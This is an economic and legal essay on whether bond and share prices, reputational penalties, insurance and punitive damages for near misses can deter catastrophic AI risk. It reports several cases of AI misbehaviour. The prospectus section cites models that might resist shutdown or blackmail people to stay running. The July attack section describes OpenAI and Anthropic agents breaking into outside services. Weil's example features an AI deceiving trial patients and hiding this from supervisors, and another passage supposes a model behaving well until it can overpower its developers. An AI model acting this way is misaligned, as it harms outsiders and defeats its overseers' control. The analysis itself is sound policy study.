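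Andrews and Farboodi examined how US government bond yields, the returns investors receive for lending to the government, moved around the release dates of 30 major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

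In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly probability they assigned to an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be strange if faster progress towards general AI had reassured investors about extinction. The fall in bond yields might have other causes. AI could enrich people who own shares while worsening the prospects of people who buy safe bonds, or it could improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi say their data cannot settle which explanation is right.

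Even a clear rise in interest rates would be hard to interpret. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), an earlier version of the study, showed that "doom" and "bliss" have identical effects on asset prices in its model. Bliss means abundance so great that money stops mattering, so a bond is as useless as it would be after extinction. Rates could also rise because people compete to be wealthy by the time advanced AI arrives. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), this competition pushes one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16% without any risk of extinction.

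A low interest rate is also ambiguous. In a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). His result concerns growth and does not address the extinction mechanism, but if both effects occurred at once, they could mask each other.

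A deeper reason to doubt that low interest rates show a low risk of extinction is that nobody gets richer by being right about it. In most markets, traders who forecast well make money, and their larger bets push prices towards the truth. The only way to profit from forecasting extinction is to borrow now, spend the money and never repay it, but lenders limit how much anyone can borrow. Someone who borrows heavily because he expects extinction, and is wrong, spends the rest of his life in debt. A worried minority therefore has little power to move interest rates, even if it is right.

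Suppose the thesis is correct anyway, and that one developer's new model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of extinction. Interest rates would rise by about 0.1 points for everybody. A developer with $100 billion of debt would eventually pay $100 million more a year, and a government with $30 trillion of debt would pay $30 billion more. The developer would bear a tiny part of the cost it created, as with any other externality.

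High interest rates could still slow the industry as a whole. Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on data centers and chips in the coming years, according to the Los Angeles Times. If it borrowed all of that, a rise of five percentage points would cost it about $26 billion a year. But reckless and careful developers would face the same increase, as would a hospital borrowing to build a new wing, so a developer would get no discount for making its models safer.

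### Anthropic's share offering

In October 2026 Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share offering, and 93 of its 335 pages described risks. SpaceX's list of risks earlier that year filled 38 of more than 250 pages, according to an Associated Press report in Mint. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Few of these companies include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

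Anthropic warned that its models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation. It uses AI to develop its next models, which could inherit flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". New models might also arrive too quickly for the company to test them and make them safe.

A prospectus tells investors what could hurt their investment, which is why much of Anthropic's describes harm to the company. A serious accident at any AI developer, Anthropic wrote, could bring a public backlash and new regulation that "could adversely affect our business". Shareholders would survive to bear those losses. The company also said it believed that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. That may be true where a failure drives away customers, but the market cannot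 reward a precaution whose only benefit is to make extinction less likely, beyond the small gain that every company's shareholders would get.

On November 18 Anthropic set its share price at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had suggested, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Asianet Newsable reports that investors ordered nearly seven times the number of shares on offer, in a week when the Nasdaq 100 had fallen by 4.4%. Also on November 18, a group of scientists signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

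The shares opened the next morning at $111.50, up 34%, and had eased to about $107 by midday (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. SpaceX had gained 19% on its first day in June, so Anthropic's debut was strong but not exceptional.

Investors may not have believed the warning. Tom's Hardware notes that President Trump had called the developers' fears "a hoax", and that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had called them a "distraction". Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the offering.

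Alternatively, investors may have believed every word and bought the shares anyway, because avoiding them offered no protection against extinction. A fund manager who thought there was a 10% chance of extinction would have applied the same discount to everything else he could buy. He might even have wanted more AI shares, to share in the industry's profits if things went well.

Investors who saw no risk of extinction and thought Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion would have paid $83 a share. So would investors who saw a 10% risk and thought it would be worth $1.67 trillion if survival were certain, or a 25% risk and $2 trillion. The price reflects only the product of the chance of survival, (1 − *q*), and the company's value if survival were certain, *V*, and nobody knows *V* well enough to calculate *q*. The research firm New Constructs said in October that Anthropic might be worth as little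 as $144 billion. The gap between the offer price and the opening price alone is as large as the discount for a 26% chance of extinction.

Anthropic had no public share price when it published the prospectus, so there could be no price drop that could have suggested investors took the risk seriously. The warning was also hardly news, because Anthropic's founders had been talking about the dangers of AI for years. Asking investors about the risk would reveal more than watching the prices they pay.

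The demand for shares is somewhat more informative about smaller disasters. If investors had expected an accident that would bankrupt Anthropic but leave the rest of the stock market intact, they could have protected themselves by buying something else. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" would mean for the developers' growth. Investors can avoid that danger by selling, so it can affect the price.

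DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that securities law required Anthropic to warn people buying its shares, but nobody asked everyone else whether they accepted the risk. The buyers could at least demand a lower share price to compensate for the risks to their money. People who bought no shares face the same risk of extinction and get none of the profits.

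## Which harms customers and investors punish

After any disaster short of extinction, a developer's surviving customers can take their business elsewhere within days, without having to prove anything in court. If the fear of losing them made developers careful enough, the limits of liability and insurance would matter much less.

### How a bad reputation costs money

Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for an AI agent that handles its invoices. The agent would be worth $1.3 million a year to the company if nothing ever went wrong, but a serious error would cost the company $5 million. The company thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent is reliable, with a 1% risk of such an error each year, and a 20% chance that it is unreliable, with a 10% risk each year. The average risk is 2.8% a year, or $140,000 in expected losses, so the company would pay up to $1.16 million a year for the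 agent.

Then the agent makes a serious error. An unreliable agent is ten times as likely to make one, so the company should now think there is a 71% chance that its agent is unreliable. Its expected losses rise to about $370,000 a year, and the most it would pay falls to about $930,000. The developer has to cut its price by about $70,000 or lose the customer. If 1,000 similar customers hear the news and reason the same way, one $5 million error costs the developer $70 million a year.

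Reputation deters a harm only if customers see it, know whose product caused it, see it often enough to learn from it, and expect to suffer from it themselves. Catastrophes meet all four conditions poorly.

| What customers need | A chatbot that invents facts | A model that helps terrorists make a virus |
|---|---|---|
| To see the harm | They catch mistakes in ordinary use | They see nothing until people fall ill |
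| To know whose product caused it | The answer is on their screen | The terrorists may have used several models |
| To see it repeatedly | It happens constantly, and reviewers compare products | It may happen once, or never |
| To suffer from it | They act on the wrong answer | They are a small fraction of the victims |

Catastrophes are so rare that even customers who pay close attention learn little from years without one. Suppose they think a developer is equally likely to be careful, with a 0.01% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, or reckless, with a 0.1% chance. After five years without a catastrophe, they should still put the chance that it is reckless at 49.9%, so a careful developer gets almost no credit for its care.

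Punishment also depends on knowing who is to blame. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in 1989 that an airline's shares fell after a crash only if the airline was at fault. Crash investigators can usually establish the cause from the wreckage and the flight recorders. If terrorists used three chatbots to help with an attack, one of them an open model running on their own computer, customers might never learn which developer to avoid.

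### Customers and strangers

If the invoice agent's $5 million error had hurt strangers instead, the agent would still be worth $1.3 million to the company that uses it. The company would keep paying the same price unless it cared about the strangers or expected them to sue.

Trout's examples of catastrophes divide the same way. In one, a coding agent harms its developer's own customer, a major technology platform, by introducing a bug that shuts down systems everywhere. In another, an escaped model mostly harms people who have never dealt with its developer, so deterrence depends mainly on lawsuits.

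The market doesn't provide exactly the right amount of safety for customers either. In the economic models that Trout reviews, firms take too little care when buyers can't judge how safe a product is. When rival products are close substitutes, firms can spend too much on safety to win each other's customers. A good reputation can make up for missing information, but less well as the number of competitors grows. Businesses have particular trouble judging the AI they buy, because the models are complex, their training data is secret and new versions arrive every few months.

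Developers have strong commercial reasons to fix many faults. Trout argues that whichever company stopped its models from inventing facts would gain a large advantage, so all developers work on it. But a company that made its model less likely to cause a once-in-a-century disaster would have little to show its customers. He points to reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, or running them only after release. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems.

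Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said that safety research deserved more priority. When the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, the same share wanted more priority, but fewer answered "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. A change of wording is weak support for that conclusion, and the survey measured experts' opinions rather than developers' spending. The reports of rushed tests are better evidence.

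### What falling share prices reveal

Economists estimate the cost of a lost reputation from share prices. When bad news breaks, they compare the company's shares with the movement they would have expected given the rest of the market. The extra fall is what investors think the news will cost. Some of that cost is fines, damages and cleaning up, so

reputational loss = fall in market value − expected legal costs.

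If a $10 billion company's stock falls 2% further than expected, its shareholders lose an extra $200 million. If they expect $40 million in legal costs, the other $160 million presumably reflects business they expect the company to lose.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, used this method to test whether polluters lose more than they pay in penalties. They collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000. According to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the same title, shares fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation. In the 148 cases with penalty figures, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's value but shares fell by 0.62%, so none of the loss could be attributed to reputation.

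Some of those cases reached the press only when the company settled. Excluding those cases, the estimate attributed about a fifth of shareholders' losses to reputation, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Shares fell further when the eventual fine was larger, but the type of environmental harm made no clear difference. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that the law, rather than lost reputation, mainly disciplined polluters.

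*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis on the original data and then on more recent violations, and again found no significant reputational loss on average. In the newer cases, penalties were higher in dollars but smaller relative to the companies' value.

By contrast, earlier work by members of the same team found that lost reputation made up more than 90% of what fraud cost the companies that committed it, according to Mirova. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman reported in 1985 that shareholders of drug and car makers lost far more from product recalls than the recalls cost. Other economists later re-examined the car recalls and found little effect, so the evidence is weaker for recalls than for fraud.

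*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) compares both kinds of victim within one industry. It examines penalties that British financial regulators and the London Stock Exchange announced between 2001 and January 2011. These authorities usually said nothing until they had finished a case, then announced the offence and the penalty together. That makes the total loss easier to measure than in the United States, where investors often learn about a case in stages over several years. The study found 83 cases involving listed companies and excluded 43, mostly because news had leaked early or the size of the compensation was unclear.

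In the remaining 40 cases, the average reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, but it occurred only when the company had wronged its customers or investors. When the victims were other people, as with money laundering, the announcement had no effect on the share price. The sample is small, and third-party cases are only part of it, but the pattern matches the American results. In a column for VoxEU, the researchers concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties.

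These studies cover ordinary wrongdoing, and the average fine or damage award for pollution was $13.2 million. People might well boycott a developer whose model had killed thousands of strangers. But a boycott can cost a company at most its entire value, and limited liability caps damages at the same amount. The two losses combined can't exceed that amount either, so if customers have already destroyed a $1.5 trillion developer, a court can't take another $1.5 trillion from its shareholders.

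AI developers will probably lose customers over some harms to third parties, as long as customers think the same fault could hurt them. If an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computers, any business that has given a similar agent access to its own computers learns something alarming about the product. Pollution may be a poor guide to AI in this respect, because customers learn very little about the quality of a company's chemicals from a spill.

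### A reputation shared with rivals

After a nuclear accident, people may fear every reactor, including those run by more careful companies. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island hurt the whole American nuclear industry. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout notes that such accidents also strengthened anti-nuclear movements in Germany and Switzerland.

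An AI disaster might do the same to AI developers. Suppose there are four, each worth $1 trillion, and a disaster at any one of them would cut the value of all four by 30%. The total loss would be $1.2 trillion, but the company responsible would bear only $300 billion of it. If that company halved a 1% yearly risk of disaster, the expected benefit to all four would be $6 billion a year, of which it would receive $1.5 billion. It would therefore turn down a precaution that did this for $3 billion a year, even though its rivals would gain $4.5 billion a year from it.

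On the same figures, each developer would lose $300 billion from an accident at any of the other three, so it has a reason to watch them. American reactor owners acted on the same kind of reason after Three Mile Island by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, collects good practices and gives operators report cards. The institute mostly relies on peer pressure, but it once helped to force out a plant owner's chief executive by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers this unusually effective self-regulation, but notes that the threat of tougher government rules helps to sustain it.

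A shared reputation can also encourage companies to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did.

AI developers have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout says it has a very long way to go before it resembles the nuclear institute. Its job is also harder because AI developers compete for the same customers, so a developer that helps a rival release a safer model may also help that rival win customers. Most American electricity companies in 1979 had a local monopoly and could help each other without losing customers.

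Developers with good intentions can still release a dangerous model by mistake. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, there is a 41% chance that at least one will release such a model. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

### Shareholders who own everything

Many people invest through index funds, which hold shares in almost every large company. If an AI disaster wrecked banks, airlines and shops, these investors would lose money on all of them. They therefore have a reason to want more caution from an AI developer than someone who owned only that developer's shares would.

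The shareholders of the $2 trillion developer described earlier would refuse to delay a model, because the delay would cost $20 billion in lost customers and save them only $10 billion in expected losses. But if $5 trillion of the harm to everyone else took the form of lower share prices at other companies, the delay would save investors who owned the whole market another $25 billion. Their total savings would be $35 billion, so they should accept the delay. It might also cost them less than $20 billion, because many of the lost customers would go to rival developers that they also own.

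Index fund managers have much less to gain. A manager whose fund owned 5% of every company would make its clients $750 million richer by securing the delay. At a fee of 0.1% a year, its own income would rise by only $750,000 a year, which might not pay for the campaign.

Climate change offers some evidence on whether such investors act. José Azar and colleagues found in 2021 that the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, focused their engagement on large companies with high carbon emissions. Companies in which the three held more shares later cut their emissions more. The managers may have caused those cuts, or they may have happened to own more of the companies that would have made them anyway. Also in 2021, all three managers helped a small activist fund win seats on ExxonMobil's board. But the fund had argued that Exxon's strategy was bad for Exxon's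 own shareholders, so the managers' votes don't prove that they were protecting their other holdings.

BlackRock backed 47% of environmental and social shareholder proposals in 2021 but about 4% in 2024. A 2024 proposal asking Apple to report on its use of AI won 37.5% of the vote, but it concerned ethics in Apple's own business, not catastrophes. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders control most of the votes, so index funds couldn't force a delay even if they all wanted one. Diversified investors may have a good reason to press for safety, but so far they have done little to make AI developers more careful.

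### The July attack

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI didn't notice the attack until after someone had notified the FBI. By July 28, OpenAI had found four other services that its agents had breached. Anthropic then checked its own records and found three unrelated break-ins by its models.

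This was a small version of Trout's escaped model. The damage was limited and the victims were outsiders, so the studies of polluters suggest OpenAI would face little commercial punishment beyond any legal costs. But the attack was visible, OpenAI had admitted responsibility, and businesses that used its agents had reason to worry about their own systems. If reputation can discipline developers for near misses, it should have done so here.

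OpenAI's measured costs from the Hugging Face hack were small relative to its revenue. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis that’s costing OpenAI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent 3 million hours of chip time investigating and searched more than 7 billion logs. Experts put the cost at $4 million to $15 million, most likely about $7 million. OpenAI's annualized revenue was around $40 billion that summer, so it took in $7 million about every hour and a half. The investigation may not have required extra spending, since OpenAI could have used computing time already set aside for research. One of its engineers said it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", which probably cost far more, but nobody has put a figure on it.

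Investors didn't turn away from Anthropic after its three break-ins. They had valued it at $965 billion in its last private funding round, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, and they valued it at around $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November. The break-ins may still have lowered its value. A 5% penalty would have come to $100 billion, but nobody could have detected it in a company whose value had doubled within months.

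Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Morningstar that rogue AI is a real investment risk, an operational one that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and a loss of trust among business customers. The developer itself would bear most of these costs. Rolfes also said that Anthropic needs to become so embedded in its customers' work that switching would be almost impossible. If it succeeds, it will have less to fear from losing those customers' trust.

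Reputation can also give a developer reasons to keep quiet. A former OpenAI employee told Forlini that the company feared leaks and that his friends there had stopped talking about the attack. Many people praised OpenAI's eventual candor, so openness can bring some reward. But a developer that never examines its logs won't find anything embarrassing to disclose. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he was "not really sure" why any leading developer wouldn't monitor its agents constantly.

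### Why did OpenAI pause?

Besides investigating, OpenAI retired the unreleased model involved in the attack, according to The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*. It also paused work on a different model, Astra, after deciding that Astra had crossed a critical threshold in its cyberattack capability, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In September it paused training of its latest models and shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in its safety tests, the Associated Press reported.

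Pressure from customers doesn't explain these decisions very well. OpenAI lost no sales by retiring a model it had never meant to release. The demands for information in July came mostly from other AI executives and security researchers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by promising a review and a technical report, but didn't say when they would appear.

Investors may have mattered more. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini argues that its handling of the attack was likely to affect their price. Concern about the share price would explain the expensive investigation and the detailed public account. It is a weaker explanation for shelving a new product, which would normally make the shares less attractive, unless OpenAI feared that another incident would lower the price more than the delay would.

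OpenAI also had legal and political reasons for caution. Hacking is a felony when a person does it, and the law on hacking by an AI agent is unclear. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and lawsuits were possible. A week after the admission, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Washington asking for a speedy rollout of its latest model. He needed officials' trust, and the break-in had given them a reason to doubt the company.

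Conviction explains some of the evidence better than commercial pressure does. OpenAI paused work on Astra because of its capabilities, even though Astra hadn't attacked Hugging Face. A company that cared only about bad publicity could have waited for Astra to do something wrong. But OpenAI had just lost control of another model, so it had good practical reasons to secure its systems before working on a more dangerous model, whatever its managers thought about catastrophe.

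Several of these motives most likely worked together, and nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. Reputation probably played a larger part in the investigation and the public explanations than in the pauses. A pause with no recent scandal and no upcoming share sale would be much better evidence of conviction.

### Will the market reward safety?

Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so investors can use them to test part of the company's claim that the market will reward reliable and secure AI. Suppose the company is worth $2 trillion when news breaks of a near miss that hurt none of its customers, and its shares fall 3% further than expected, a loss of $60 billion. If investors expected only $5 billion in legal costs, the other $55 billion would be strong evidence that a company can suffer a reputational loss for harm to strangers. If the shares fell by only 0.25%,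 or $5 billion, legal costs would explain the whole loss, as they did for the polluters.

The shares of other developers would also be informative. They would rise if investors expected customers to move to companies they trusted more, and fall if investors expected the whole industry to suffer.

Even a large fall would show only that the market punishes incidents after they happen. To show that it rewards precautions, researchers would need to compare two models of similar ability, one with better safeguards against, say, helping terrorists. They could then see whether customers paid more for the safer model even though the safeguards did nothing for them. A higher price for a model that invents fewer facts wouldn't count, because customers would obviously pay for that.

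Rolfes advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its most capable models. Dario Amodei seems to expect some such pressure. The Hindustan Times reports that when the shares began trading, he promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He would have had less reason to promise to resist business pressure if he were sure the market would reward that caution.

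## Punitive damages for near misses

The July attack on Hugging Face seems to have cost OpenAI little in lost business, and an ordinary lawsuit could recover only the damage its agents did. Gabriel Weil's January 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts also award punitive damages after a near miss, an incident that did limited harm but came from conduct that could have caused a catastrophe. Weil wants developers to pay for the risk of a catastrophe beforehand, since nobody could collect damages for the catastrophe itself.

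### From a small harm to a large award

Weil's standard example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its supervisors. Some patients fall ill and sue. The court then does three things:

1. It works out compensation for the patients in the usual way.
2. It asks what risk of an uninsurable catastrophe the developer created by training or deploying this system, given what the developer knew or should have known at the time.
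3. It adds punitive damages, so that a developer deciding whether to release such a system expects to pay for both kinds of harm.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion incident and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million. The developer will never pay for the catastrophe if it happens, so the whole $100 million has to come from the 1% of cases in which the smaller incident happens. That requires $10 billion in punitive damages on top of $1 billion in compensation. Before release, the developer then expects to pay $10 million in compensation and $100 million in punitive damages, which together equal the expected harm from both events.

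Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one plaintiff's share of the punitive damages:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ).

*N* is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total harm the developer could expect to cause and pay for. If one plaintiff suffers the whole $1 billion loss and *C*ₜ is $10 million, *C*ₚ/*C*ₜ is 100. Multiplying that by an *N* of $100 million gives $10 billion. The last ratio, which is 1 here, adjusts for how closely the small harm is related to the large one.

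Weil defines *C*ₜ as expected harm but then, inconsistently, suggests that courts could simply measure the harm the system actually did. *C*ₜ would then be $1 billion instead of $10 million, and the award would fall to $100 million. The developer's expected payment would be 1% of that, or $1 million, for a risk worth $100 million.

Weil's later numbers for the clinical trial have the same gap. One hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, and the court finds that the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil would award each patient $20 million in punitive damages, or $2 billion in total, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. But that amount is right only if the trial was certain to go wrong. If it had a one-in-ten chance of going wrong, the total award should be $20 billion.

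### Which precautions carry over

A developer might prevent the small harm without doing anything about the large one, so Weil includes an elasticity. If precautions that halve the expected harm to the plaintiff also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. *E*ₚ is the elasticity for the plaintiff's injury, and *E*ₐ is the average for all the harms the developer could pay for.

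Suppose the $1 billion incident could happen in two ways, each with a 0.5% chance. The model might deceive its operators to finish a task (elasticity 1), or it might make an arithmetic error in hospital prescriptions (elasticity 0.2). The average elasticity is 0.6, so the punitive award would be about $16.7 billion for the deception and $3.3 billion for the error. The developer still expects to pay $100 million in total, but five-sixths of that now comes from the risk that its model deceives people.

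Only the relative size of the elasticities matters, which is a weakness. If every likely incident had an elasticity of 0.2, the last ratio would be 1 and each award would be the full $10 billion. The developer would then pay for catastrophic risk through incidents that had little to do with that risk. This does no harm if courts can measure *N*, because a developer that made catastrophe less likely would still pay less. If courts can't measure *N*, the developer will mostly learn to avoid the incidents.

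### Why strict liability and insurance come with it

Victims can't win punitive damages unless they win the case, and under negligence they must identify a reasonable precaution that would have protected them. That is hard when nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably safe. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines that OpenAI does all the standard testing on a new model and someone then tricks it into running a huge internet scam. OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Product liability is also difficult to establish, because someone who sues over a dangerous design usually has to show that a reasonable safer design existed. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that a reasonable precaution or a safer design existed.

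Weil would require insurance because some developers don't believe in the danger, so the threat of damages won't make them careful. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the required cover to match, so more capable models would need more cover. A developer could not release a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer's investors put up the money. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told California's advisers that insurance, in turn, probably won't work without liability, since the developer would have no damages to insure against.

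The threshold for punitive damages would also depend on how much insurance developers could buy. Weil told AXRP that courts should start with a low estimate of what is insurable and let developers prove them wrong. If a developer showed that it could buy a $100 billion policy, compensation would cover harms up to $100 billion, and only the risk of larger harms would count towards punitive damages.

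### Too few near misses

Trout raised four objections to the plan in 2024. One is that harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. For example, an AI system that could overpower its developers might behave perfectly until it was ready to try.

Weil replies that near misses don't have to be common, and don't even have to happen if developers expect them and take care to avoid them. He thinks a system might fail in a small way first because its goals are narrow, or because it is not yet capable enough. For example, it could start scamming people online to build up resources and be caught before it got further. But he concedes in *The limits of liability* that his mechanism would not work for any catastrophes that are unlikely to give warning.

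Punitive damages also work only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes, because a developer can't pay an unlimited award. The largest catastrophe that punitive damages can cover is the most the developer and its insurers can pay, multiplied by the number of near misses per catastrophe. By Weil's figures, 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would let punitive damages cover harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum, while ten would cover only ten times that maximum. The $100 trillion example worked because it assumed 10,000 near misses per catastrophe.

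With the $20 billion of insurance that Trout thought possible, courts could charge developers in full for a $10 trillion accident that kills a million people if there were at least 500 near misses for each such accident. Extinction, at $80,000 trillion, would require 4 million near misses, or 40,000 if a developer could pay $2 trillion. The proposal could therefore do a lot about smaller catastrophes but little about extinction, unless near misses were extremely frequent.

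### Fixing the small failures only

Developers could also respond by eliminating the near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil calls this a potential Goodhart problem, after the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target.

His formula offers some protection if a developer makes the $1 billion incident less likely without making catastrophe less likely, because the award for each incident rises to offset the change. That works until the award is more than the developer can pay. In this table, the expected harm from catastrophe stays at $100 million, and the developer has $100 billion left after paying compensation.

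| Chance of the $1 billion incident | Punitive damages needed | What the developer can pay | Expected punitive payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 million |
| 0.01% | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $10 million |
| 0.001% | $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 million |

Reducing the chance of an incident from 1% to 0.1% saves the developer nothing in punitive damages. Reducing it to 0.01% saves $90 million, as much as it would save by removing 90% of the catastrophic risk. These figures assume that the court knows how unlikely the incident has become. If the court kept awarding $10 billion, hiding small failures would save the developer money from the first reduction below 1%.

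Weil wants courts to give the elasticity heavy weight, so that developers gain most from precautions that reduce both kinds of harm. But if a developer trained its model to stop telling small lies, the court would have to decide whether the training had made the model honest or had taught it to lie only when it could get away with it, and even the developer may not know which.

### Putting a number on the risk

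Weil suggests that courts estimate *N* from safety tests. For each route to catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the model could take it, and another the chance that it would if it could. Multiplying these chances by the harm and adding the results across routes gives a lower bound, because the tests will miss some routes. The jury must assess the danger a reasonable person would have seen at release, not the danger remaining at trial, which is close to zero because the developer has probably withdrawn the model by then.

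Trout expects such estimates to be ad hoc, to vary widely from one court to another, and to leave out much of what experts know. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk needs an estimate of this kind, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. He thinks errors don't matter much as long as juries aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

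That last argument fails when some awards are more than the developer can pay. Suppose the right award is $10 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $2 billion or $18 billion, so they are right on average. If the developer has only $12 billion, it will pay either $2 billion or $12 billion, an average of $7 billion. The more widely the awards vary, the less it expects to pay.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault for harm done by AI, cites earlier work by Hans that found no support for the simple idea that juries make companies pay more because they are rich. It also cites an antitrust experiment by Diamond and Casper showing that telling jurors about the consequences of a verdict can change what they decide. So jurors who learned that a one-in-a-million estimate would become a $10 billion award might well choose a different estimate.

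The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a formula that would give juries less discretion. The more items an incident matches on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone, the higher the punitive damages. Weil finds the weights arbitrary and points out that many items, such as whether a system was improving itself, aren't simple yes-or-no questions. He would welcome a formula with inputs that juries could easily estimate, which a legislature could then write into law, but he doesn't think anyone has one yet.

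Trout also argues that punitive damages would send developers such an indirect and noisy signal that they might prefer to invest in lawyers. The $10 billion example supports this. A developer could wait until after an incident to hire a $100 million legal team. If the team could halve the award, its expected cost would be $1 million and the expected saving $50 million. A safety measure that halved the catastrophic risk would also save an expected $50 million, but the developer would have to pay for it whether or not an incident occurred. If the developer already planned to hire the lawyers, the safety measure would reduce expected damages by only $25 million, so the developer would reject a measure that cost $40 million.

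Weil's best answer to this is the insurance requirement, because developers would have to pay the premium before release. But insurers would also expect to hire good lawyers.

### What American law allows

Trout's remaining objection is legal. He says the plan would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages, may violate the Constitution, and would require a major change to all of tort law.

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a developer that followed standard practice would generally not owe them. Weil thinks this rule misses the purpose of punitive damages, which is to deter conduct that compensation alone would not deter enough. He draws on the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who argued in 1998 that an injurer who escapes liability three times out of four should pay four times the harm when a court does hold him liable.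 Courts haven't adopted that rule, and Weil admits they are unlikely to adopt his. He also compares his plan to criminal law, which punishes attempted murder more severely than an assault that causes the same injury. The comparison gives his plan little support, because those crimes differ in intent, which is close to the malice that courts already look for.

The Supreme Court has also limited the size of punitive awards under the Due Process Clause, which protects people from arbitrary punishment. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), it rejected a $2 million punitive award to a man who had lost $4,000 when BMW sold him a repainted car as new. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), it overturned $145 million in punitive damages on $1 million of compensation. The Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and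 suggested that even four times might be close to the limit. Calandrillo's *Penalizing Punitive Damages* (2012) criticizes this limit on economic grounds as "an arbitrary line in the sand".

For the $1 billion incident, a limit of nine times compensation would allow $9 billion of the $10 billion award, and a limit of four times would allow $4 billion. In the clinical trial case, punitive damages are 200 times compensation, so a limit of nine times would allow only $90 million of the $2 billion. The ratio limit therefore weakens the plan most when society has been luckiest and a near miss hurts few people.

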